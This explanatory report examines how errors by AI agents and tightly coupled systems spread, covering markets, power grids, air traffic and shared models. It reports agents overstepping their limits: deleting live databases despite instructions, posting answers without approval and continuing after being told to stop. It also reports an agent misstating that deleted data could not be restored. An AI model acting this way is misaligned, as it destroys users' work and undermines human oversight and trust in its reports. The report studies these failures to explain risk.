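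If the checks catch 90% of errors instead of 99%, ten times as many get through. At the higher volume, the checks would have to catch 99.99% of errors to keep lasting harms at one a day. The assumption that 1% are irreversible is close to the 0.8% that Anthropic found among its customers' agents, but Anthropic's figure covers all actions, and harmful ones may be irreversible more often. Most lasting harms would be small, though, such as the loss of someone's holiday photos.

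### What happened in the known incidents

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose product builds software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to change nothing without his permission. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback function and it worked. Replit then began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

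The facts of a case at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, are more disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, about a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and it chose to delete and rebuild the whole environment. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require.

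Amazon denies that AI was to blame and calls the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It attributes the interruption to user error, saying an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It also says the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one of its two regions in mainland China. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Kiro could have chosen a bad action that the engineer's permissions allowed. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

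In March 2026, an agent at Meta caused harm without changing any system itself. According to Futurism, an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers could access sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see. Meta said that nobody mishandled user data, that the employee who acted on the answer knew it came from a bot, and that other checks would have prevented the incident.

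The fastest of these errors hit PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the error to 24 April 2026. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in a test environment. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. In about nine seconds, it deleted the live database and apparently its backups.

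The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If so, the deletion was a reckless mistake about the facts, but a model's own explanation is weak evidence of what it believed.

PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, thought his newest recoverable backup was three months old. In a copy of his post on Readwise, he writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway says it restored the data from separate disaster backups 30 minutes after connecting with him. But the disruption lasted about 30 hours, so most of the delay probably came after he raised the alarm and before someone able to help took up the case.

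Detection was much slower in a case where no agent made a decision. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse. The earliest began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic began releasing a fix on 4 September.

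The company's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The three faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. One of the faults had existed since at least December 2024, but a workaround for another problem had hidden it. Engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed that problem's cause, and this exposed the hidden fault.

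| Incident | Time until people noticed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Not clearly reported; the user found the deletion | Rollback restored the data |
| Anthropic, August–September 2025 | About three weeks until an investigation | First fix after 30 days, fully released after about six weeks |
| AWS and Kiro, December 2025 | Not reported | Service interrupted for 13 hours |
| Meta, March 2026 | Less than two hours | Access closed, but nobody can reverse a disclosure |
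| PocketOS, April 2026 | Ten minutes at most | Data restored after about 30 hours of disruption |

None of these incidents came close to being a disaster. They suggest that people notice errors quickly when something they are using breaks, and slowly when many results get slightly worse. At PocketOS, the agent had finished before anyone could have intervened, so quick detection didn't help contain the damage and the company depended entirely on being able to undo it.

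### Do people check what a machine recommends?

Meta's defence relies on people checking advice when they know it comes from a machine. This is doubtful because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the ratings themselves. The ratings for the first ten images were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

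The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show exactly how many of these errors the suggestions caused. It also put no patients at risk, which may have made the radiologists less careful. But the suggestions were wrong much more often than a good AI system's would be, and people probably pay less attention when errors are rare. If human approval caught only 45.5% of harmful actions and no other check helped, the 10 million daily actions in the earlier example would produce about 55 lasting harms a day instead of one.

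Organisations can reduce the bias by having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. This takes more time, which is a serious drawback when the number of decisions is growing quickly.

### The outages of November 2026

Several American banks, Microsoft, Apple and the National Security Agency all had failures within about a week in mid-November 2026. Some officials blamed hurried software patches that were meant to close security flaws. AI models have made it much faster to find such flaws, and organisations rush to close them because attackers have similar tools.

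*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a report in The Washington Sun that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told Congress that rushed fixes had caused the outages. The report relied on three unnamed people, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified it. But Senator Mark Warner's office also linked botched patches to the NSA and bank outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that companies were patching on a much larger scale than before (Deutscher, 2026, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*).

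The work of patching software had grown. Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. A testing team that had stayed the same size and tested each fix separately would have had about an eighth as much time for each one. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect.

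If this explanation is right, the AI tools may have made no error. The flaws they found could all have been real, and the outages would have come from changes that people approved without enough testing. That is closer to structural risk than to an AI mistake, because it arises from many organisations hurrying at once. But it resembles the second case in the arithmetic above, where the number of actions rises while the checks get worse. Forlini also points out that nobody outside these organisations knows what the tools reported to staff, so the reports may have overstated how urgent some flaws were.

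The organisations' own explanations are more varied. Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, blamed an internal software bug, and Apple blamed a faulty internal update. Microsoft blamed two bugs, one of which had gone undetected for three months. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* reports that the NSA cited scheduled maintenance and did not mention AI, although such maintenance can include patches. Warner called his assessment preliminary. An engineer's blog post, Rands in Repose's *Is Everything Broken?*, points instead to the many complex changes companies make in the weeks before Black Friday to prepare for heavy traffic.

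It is also unclear whether outages had become more common. Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that Downdetector counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, compared with a typical five. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Downdetector's research chief described the outages as "a bit of a coincidence" and saw a falling trend.

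The number of complaints depends heavily on how popular a service is. UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million US outage reports in a week* attributes nearly 3.9 million reports to the Microsoft outage alone, about 60% of the total for the week to 17 November. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) reports that a Wharton School researcher, using other data, found what is probably the worst run of outages in 13 years. Rushed patches probably contributed to some of the bank and NSA failures, but the evidence that they caused a general rise in outages is weak, and Downdetector doesn't establish causes.

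Officials expect more such disruption. *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared it to the sore arm after a vaccination. The comparison is reasonable if the flaws are dangerous and the outages brief, because delaying a patch also leaves a system open to attack.

### What can undo tools, permissions and staged release cover?

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes how Railway changed its systems after the PocketOS deletion. Railway's website already delayed every deletion by 48 hours so that customers could change their minds, but the agent had sent its command through an older API that deleted data immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to that API.

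A delay of this kind works only if someone notices the error before the delay ends. The fault in Claude's servers lasted 30 days, far longer than 48 hours. Backups can undo older errors, but restoring one discards all the valid changes made since, and a backup stored with the original may be lost along with it. Neither a delay nor a backup helps once an effect has left the computer system. For example, restoring a customer database doesn't undo a leak, because strangers have already read the data.

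Limits on permissions prevent some errors from having any effect. Railway lets customers restrict an access token, which works like a password for programs, to a single project. But the token the agent had found on the user's computer gave access to the entire account. Crane says he had created it for routine work on web addresses and did not know it could delete live data. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's design made it easy to create a token with more access than the work required.

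Even well-chosen permissions do not prevent errors within an agent's proper job, such as an invoice agent paying the wrong supplier. A spending limit would cap the loss from each payment, but many small errors could still add up. At Meta, the agent needed only the ability to post text for its mistake to take effect, because a person with greater permissions carried out its advice.

Staged release means giving a new version to a small group of users before everyone else. It works well for faults that are common and quickly visible. But if a fault affects one request in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including an affected request. Anthropic normally releases changes to small groups first, and it still missed the three faults. A fault can also become more harmful after the trial, as one did when Anthropic changed how it distributed traffic. For security patches,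 a longer trial leaves most computers vulnerable for longer.

Staged release tests software, so it offers little protection against an unusual decision that an agent makes once. Operators need a way to halt the agent when it makes such a decision. Futurism reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told an agent to stop deleting her e-mails, but it carried on. An operator can avoid this problem by cutting off the agent's access instead of sending it a message. A person would still have been too slow to save PocketOS's database, so some limits have to be automatic, such as a block on deleting more than a few records at a time.

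### Which errors are missing from the record?

Known incidents are a biased sample, because people can only report the errors they notice. They notice a deleted database at once, but may never notice a wrong figure in a company's accounts. Suppose agents delete 100 databases and corrupt another 100, and people discover 95 of the deletions and 5 of the corruptions. The public record would omit half of the errors, and 95% of the incidents in it would be deletions, which people notice quickly.

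Companies also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. The AWS and Meta cases became public through news reports based on employees' accounts or internal documents, and the PocketOS case through a post by its founder that got millions of views. Successful checks are underreported too, since journalists rarely write about an agent whose harmful action a reviewer stopped. Researchers can therefore use the public cases to study how checks fail, but not to estimate how often they fail.

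An organisation can estimate what it is missing by having two reviewers search the same set of actions independently. If one finds 50 errors, the other finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the second reviewer has found 20 of the first reviewer's 50, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the errors, there are about 100 in total:

estimated total = (50 × 40) / 20 = 100

Together the reviewers found 70 errors, so about 30 remain undiscovered. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for both reviewers to see, which is likely when both lack the same information or use the same AI model.

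## How can a small error bring down a market, a power grid or an air traffic network?

In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. Markets, power grids and air traffic networks are all tightly coupled to some degree, and in each of them a fairly ordinary event has disrupted a whole country or region within hours. AI caused none of the failures described here, but they show how far an error can spread in such a system, whether a person or a machine makes it.

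### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such failures after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine tight coupling with interactive complexity, in which parts affect each other in ways that neither designers nor operators foresee.

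At Three Mile Island, the main pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left the valves in their pipes closed. A relief valve then opened to reduce the reactor pressure and stuck open. The operators thought it had closed, because the light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the command to close. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Any one of these faults would have been easy to handle alone, but the operators faced all of them at once and had no time to work out what was happening.

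Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling are each much less dangerous alone. A university is complex, but its staff usually have days to sort out a muddled timetable. A dam can fail very quickly, but engineers can predict where the water will go. He also thought that organisations managing both properties face a dilemma. Local staff need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow strict central procedures because tight coupling leaves no time for discussion.

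Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help. The political scientist Scott Sagan later described three ways in which a backup can make a system less safe. It adds parts that can interact with the others, it encourages staff to assume that someone else will catch a problem, and it tempts managers to run the system faster. The first effect is easy to express:

P(failure) = P(main part fails) × P(backup fails | main part fails) + P(backup causes a failure)

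Suppose the main part fails on 1 day in 1,000, and the backup then fails 1 time in 100. Together they should fail on only 1 day in 100,000. But if the backup itself brings the system down on 1 day in 500, the system fails about twice as often as it would without the backup.

In January 2023, the US Federal Aviation Administration briefly stopped all departures in the country. According to Insurance Journal (2023), contractors had accidentally deleted files while correcting the synchronisation between a live database and its backup. More than 11,000 flights were delayed or cancelled.

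### Organisations that rarely fail

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, thought Perrow was too pessimistic. They studied American aircraft carriers, a nuclear power plant in California and the FAA's air traffic control system. All three are complex and tightly coupled, yet they rarely have serious accidents. Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

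These organisations treat small errors as signs of a larger problem and reward staff for reporting them. They answer Perrow's dilemma by following the hierarchy on ordinary days and putting whoever knows most about the problem in charge in an emergency, regardless of rank.

Both sides have trouble with evidence. The Berkeley group chose organisations already known for their safety, so it could not show how often others with the same habits fail. Perrow's theory is hard to refute because, if a system has no accident, the theory's defenders can say that the system was not complex enough or has been lucky so far.

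Sagan tried to test the two theories against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear arsenal, where the optimistic theory should do well, since the military had ample money and strict discipline and had never started a war by accident. He searched the records and found many more near misses than that theory would predict, including some caused by the safety devices themselves. He concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better. However, they were all near misses, so the Berkeley group could reply that something kept stopping the errors in time.

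An accident can also be inevitable but rare. One with a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year is inevitable over a long enough period, but most people would accept that risk for a useful technology. The important question is whether AI makes such accidents more common. AI agents add hard-to-predict parts to a system and act faster than people can follow. But an AI system that understood Three Mile Island's instruments might have told the operators about the stuck valve within minutes.

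### The flight stoppage of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Installing one device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, triggered the stoppage. Nobody investigating it has blamed AI.

The fullest account comes from the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, whose testimony to Congress appears in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. It rests on a preliminary analysis. Combined with other reports, the sequence was roughly this:

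1. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's communications network, was replacing old copper lines with fibre. Each new line needs a device that translates between the older and newer parts of the network. A technician tried to install one in El Dorado on 21 October and failed.
2. He tried again on 13 November. He did not know that the main fibre line had a fault, which kept the device from configuring itself properly. Bedford said that he "ultimately forced it through".
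3. The device sent a flood of messages over a backup copper line and into the rest of the network. Its maker's chief executive told Burke (2026), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*, that someone had enabled multicasting, a feature for sending messages to many recipients at once, although this job did not need it.
4. The network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That is only 200 to 250 a second, but it was too much for the older equipment. Some of the old routers dated from 2001 and were due for replacement in 2006, according to The Korea Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding* (2026).
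5. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground* (2026) reports that the trouble affected both their primary and their backup lines.
6. L3Harris cut off El Dorado and a second site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had installed a similar device three weeks earlier. The FAA also disabled the broadcasting function on about 60 other devices. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

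Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, though MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that the stoppage did not cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* reports 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

The parties agree about the flood but dispute who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blames an error by L3Harris and says the device itself was sound, although he admits the FAA should have supervised the company better. On 2 December he asked his department's inspector general to investigate, according to MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*.

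The stoppage fits Perrow's theory well. A hidden fault, a determined technician and an unnecessary feature were each fairly harmless alone, and the backup line spread the problem to everyone else. L3Harris had installed the same kind of device 68 times without trouble, but by the rule of three, that record rules out only failure rates above about 4%. The FAA plans to convert more than 3,600 routers, so a failure rate of 1% would mean about 36 failed installations, though the effects of most would presumably stay local.

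The FAA had earlier warnings too. In November 2009, a configuration error in one router in Salt Lake City took down its flight-plan system for four hours, according to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure* (2009). The agency then introduced new procedures for changing the network, but Bedford said in WSB Radio's *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* that he did not think they had been effective. In an earlier failure in Dallas, someone cut the cables of both the main and backup connections. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop at Dallas* reports that the FAA blamed L3Harris for not making sure that the backups worked.

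Yet air traffic control, one of the Berkeley group's original examples, provides evidence for both theories, because the people who run it did keep passengers safe. Aircraft already in the air landed safely, and some radio and radar kept working. WSVN's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic across* also reports Bedford's remark that the network "breaks every day" somewhere, usually without disrupting flights.

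### What it would take for an air traffic failure to kill many people

Stopping departures works because an aircraft is safe at the gate, and each one held there reduces controllers' workload. Airliners already in the air carry collision-avoidance equipment that doesn't depend on the FAA's network, and pilots have fixed procedures for losing radio contact.

An error that shows controllers a steady but false picture would be more dangerous than a flood of messages. The FAA stopped flights because the signals were visibly unreliable. If a system displayed aircraft a few miles from their true positions and everything else looked normal, controllers could direct two of them into each other before anyone thought to stop traffic.

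An air traffic network failure could easily be a disaster, but a mass catastrophe is close to physically impossible. At the busiest times, about 5,000 aircraft are over the United States. Even if each carried 100 people, an overestimate because many are small private planes, they would carry half a million people in total.

An AI agent in the technician's place might also have forced the installation through. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database did something similar when a login problem blocked its task. An agent that configured devices remotely could also make the same change at hundreds of sites in one afternoon, whereas L3Harris's technicians had to visit each one. For the FAA, the slow manual work acted as a kind of staged release, although the problem went unnoticed for the first 68 devices.

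### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent and recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the event in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-Mini contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell 9% of the whole market's trading volume in the previous minute, with no limit on the price or on how fast it could sell. The program finished the sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

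High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. They avoid holding large positions, so they soon began reselling the contracts, largely to each other. This added to the trading volume, which made the program sell faster.

A simplified model shows why that is dangerous. Suppose each contract that the program sells leads to m contracts of trading as dealers pass it around. If S is the number that the program sells in a given minute, then

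S(next minute) = 0.09 × m × S(this minute)

If m is more than about 11, sales grow every minute, even if no other investor wants to sell. The program treated high volume as a sign that many people wanted to buy. That is usually a reasonable assumption, but here much of the volume came from the program's own sales.

By 2:45 p.m., buy orders for the E-Mini had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning. The price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise. The program kept selling for about six more minutes, so the recovery did not depend on anyone finding the faulty program or stopping it.

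The fall had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together they removed most of the remaining buyers. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below their pre-crash levels.

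The 2010 flash crash wasn't purely an accident. The British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to charges that included placing large orders he meant to cancel, and American authorities say he contributed to the crash. But the design of the selling program seems to have been an honest mistake. Knight Capital's runaway program in 2012 also lacked a limit that would have been easy to add.

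Regulators responded with more circuit breakers. American exchanges now pause trading in a single share if its price moves too far, and in the whole market if the S&P 500 falls by 7%. The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. But breakers can also cause selling. In January 2016, China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and ended it for the day if the fall reached 7%. Investors hurried to sell before the second limit, the market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the breaker.

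### Could AI make a financial crisis faster?

The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that it could. In a crisis, each bank or fund has to decide whether to keep its money where it is or withdraw it before others do. If staying while others run would cost it L, running costs c, and it thinks the others will run with probability p, it should run when

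p × L > c

If L is 100 and c is 1, it should run as soon as p exceeds 1%. A false rumour that raises p from 0.5% to 2% would be enough to make it run, even if no one makes an error of logic. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to reach this decision much sooner than people, so a crisis that once took days or weeks might take minutes or hours. They also expect AI to absorb small shocks better, which would make markets calmer most of the time but the rare crises more severe.

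Bank runs have become much faster even without AI making the decisions. Washington Mutual lost $16.7 billion in deposits over about ten days in 2008. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that firms whose AI models reach similar conclusions could sell the same assets at the same time. It also suggested that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it, which would be misalignment under this report's definitions.

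There is little direct evidence that AI has made markets more fragile. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 75% of financial firms used some AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The International Monetary Fund found the same year that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, compared with less than once a year for other actively managed share funds. It also found signs that some of the AI-run funds had sold together in March 2020. But these funds are few and small, so their fast trading can't do much harm to the whole market.

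However, the economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee (2025) gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to professional traders, and found that the models copied other traders less often than people did and relied more on their own information. The models copied others more when the researchers told them to maximise profit, as a real trading firm presumably would.

Regulators may not notice if this changes. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, reported in October 2025 that most of them were at an early stage of monitoring how firms use AI and lacked comparable data.

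### Can a market crash kill people?

A market crash does little direct physical harm, and authorities can undo much of it. Exchanges can cancel trades, deposit insurance reduces what customers lose if they leave their money in a bank that fails, and central banks can lend to solvent banks that are short of cash. Danielsson and Uthemann recommend that central banks prepare lending that starts automatically, because a committee might meet too late.

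A financial crisis could still do economic damage on the scale of a mass catastrophe. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2013 that the 2007–2009 crisis may have cost the United States more than $10 trillion in lost output, which is comparable to a million deaths if each life is valued at $10 million. That crisis grew over years from bad loans, poor incentives and some fraud, rather than from a fast trading error.

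The effect on deaths is less clear. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) found that the recession lowered American death rates, partly because the air was cleaner. But Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady had projected that the crisis would cause 30,000 to 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. To kill a million people, a financial failure would probably have to stop payments for so long that shops couldn't buy food, or cause a deep recession in countries where many people are already close to hunger. Emergency credit, cash and food aid would each reduce the number of deaths.

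### The blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. The official report by a US-Canadian task force traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had not trimmed the trees under some of its lines.

At 2:14 p.m., the alarm program in FirstEnergy's control room stalled without alerting the operators, who took the silence to mean that all was well. Engineers later traced the stall to a race condition, the type of timing fault that had affected the Therac-25. The main server failed at 2:41, and the backup server that took over the stalled program failed 13 minutes later. Technical staff restarted the servers but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working.

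Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, though each was carrying less than its rated limit. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and disconnected in turn. Neighbouring utilities called to ask about problems, but the operators' screens showed none. The regional coordinator should have noticed too, but one of its analysts had turned off a monitoring tool's automatic updates to fix a fault and forgotten to turn them back on.

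At 4:05:57, another major line disconnected, and after that nobody could have intervened. Within about seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down across eight states and Ontario.

The coupling therefore became much tighter during the afternoon. If each failure causes an average of R further failures, and R is less than 1, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

When R is 0.5, one failure leads to an average of two failures in total, counting the first. When R is 0.9 the total is ten, and when it is 0.99 the total is 100. Above 1, the cascade can continue until the whole grid has failed. Each line that failed in Ohio increased the load on the remaining lines, which raised R.

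The task force concluded that operators could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:05:57. That was about 2% of what the region eventually lost. They had the authority to do this, and nearly an hour to act after the first of the three lines failed, but they did not know there was a problem.

### What AI does in grid control

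Grid operators mostly use AI to advise people. It forecasts demand and the output of wind and solar farms, and it predicts which equipment will need repair. In 2025 California's grid operator announced a trial of a language model that reads reports of planned outages and summarises them for staff. Researchers have trained AI agents to redirect power around overloaded lines, mainly in simulated grids.

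An advisory system might have helped in 2003 by comparing the phone calls with the blank alarm log and flagging the contradiction. But a failed advisory system can mislead operators by reporting nothing, as the alarms did. Better forecasts might also increase risk. If a utility uses them to run its lines closer to their limits, it saves money every day, but R rises and each error can spread further.

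In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several allied countries published sensible but nonbinding guidance called *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep a person responsible for decisions, test AI outside live systems first, and make sure the plant can continue safely if the AI fails. They prefer designs in which equipment sends data out to an AI system that can't send commands back. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions.

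AI also affects the grid through the electricity it uses. In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused several brief dips in voltage, and about 60 data centres switched to backup power almost at once. Each data centre's backup worked as intended, but together they removed 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators had to reduce generation quickly to keep the voltage from rising too far.

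### How a blackout could become a mass catastrophe

The harm from a blackout depends mostly on how long it lasts. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell (2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City, where most people had power again after a day or so. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, some homes had no electricity for almost a year, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 additional deaths in the first six months.

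That is about 0.09% of the island's population. The same share would be about 45,000 deaths among the 50 million people who lost power in 2003, and about 300,000 in the whole United States. The hurricane killed some of the victims in Puerto Rico directly, so this rate may be too high for a blackout alone. But Puerto Rico received fuel, food and generators from elsewhere. If a whole continent lost power for months, little help would come from outside, pumps would stop supplying water, and hospitals would run out of fuel. A death toll above a million would then be plausible.

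An honest error would be unlikely to cause a blackout lasting months. Operators can usually restore a grid within days if the equipment is intact, starting with power stations that need no outside supply. In 2003, automatic relays helped the blackout spread by disconnecting lines, but they also kept the lines and generators from burning out. To cause a months-long blackout, an AI system would have to defeat that protection and destroy many large transformers, which can take years to replace. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that this kind of damage is possible when they deliberately wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that opened and closed its circuit breakers at the wrong moments. An AI system could send such commands by accident, but it would have to do so at many sites, with different equipment, before anyone cut off its access.

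The layout of the grid also limits how far an error can spread. The United States and most of Canada have several largely separate grids, so a cascade in the East can't easily reach Texas or California. Within each grid, operators can use islanding, which splits off an area that generates enough power for itself. In 2003 most of New England separated from the failing grid and kept its power.

When automatic control fails, staff can also operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Crews drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked partly because the equipment still had manual controls and the crews knew how to use them. The December 2025 guidance warns that operators who rely on AI may lose such skills, and a utility might not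 discover the loss until its next emergency.

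## What happens when one AI model serves a whole population?

A shared AI model can cause the same error in many places that have no connection to each other, whereas an error in a power grid or a market spreads through the connections between its parts. If two hospitals on different continents use the same model, both can get the same wrong answer on the same day. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop and can lose everything to one disease. Errors are more likely to happen together with a shared model than with many separate ones, even if the total number of errors is no higher.

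### The same average with a wider spread

Suppose a model makes N decisions a day and gets each one wrong with probability p. The expected number of errors is Np, whether or not the errors are related. How far the actual number strays from that average depends on r, the correlation between errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Each decision adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of decisions adds r × p(1 − p), so

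variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is the square root of this.

If a model makes a million decisions a day, each with a 0.001 chance of error, it makes 1,000 errors on an average day. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so nearly every day has between 900 and 1,100 errors. If the correlation between errors in any two decisions is just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. A correlation that small would be very hard to notice in a few pairs of decisions, but its effect is large because a million decisions form about 500 billion pairs.

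The number of errors can't fall below zero, so a spread this wide means many days with few or no errors and a few days with very large numbers of them. For example, the model might make no errors on ten days out of eleven and 11,000 on the eleventh. A health service that could correct 2,000 errors a day would almost always cope if errors were independent, but this pattern would overwhelm it one day in eleven.

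The correlation alone doesn't show how bad the worst day is. The same values of p and r also fit a model that makes about 990 errors on a normal day and gets all million decisions wrong once in 100,000 days, or about 270 years. Estimating the risk of a catastrophe requires distinguishing these two patterns, but a few years of records might not contain a single total failure.

### What the theory predicts

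A shared algorithm can lead to worse decisions even under ordinary conditions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that are each hiring one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them more accurately. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. An independent ranking might have found a better candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

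Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, each of two firms can do better by using the algorithm to rank candidates, whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used their own judgement. This can happen only if the algorithm is not too much better at this than the firms, since a perfect ranking would give them the two best candidates. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

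Other researchers are more concerned about the people whom every system fails. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) divides the rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants. If the errors were independent, all three would wrongly reject 1 applicant in 1,000. If all three actually wrongly reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

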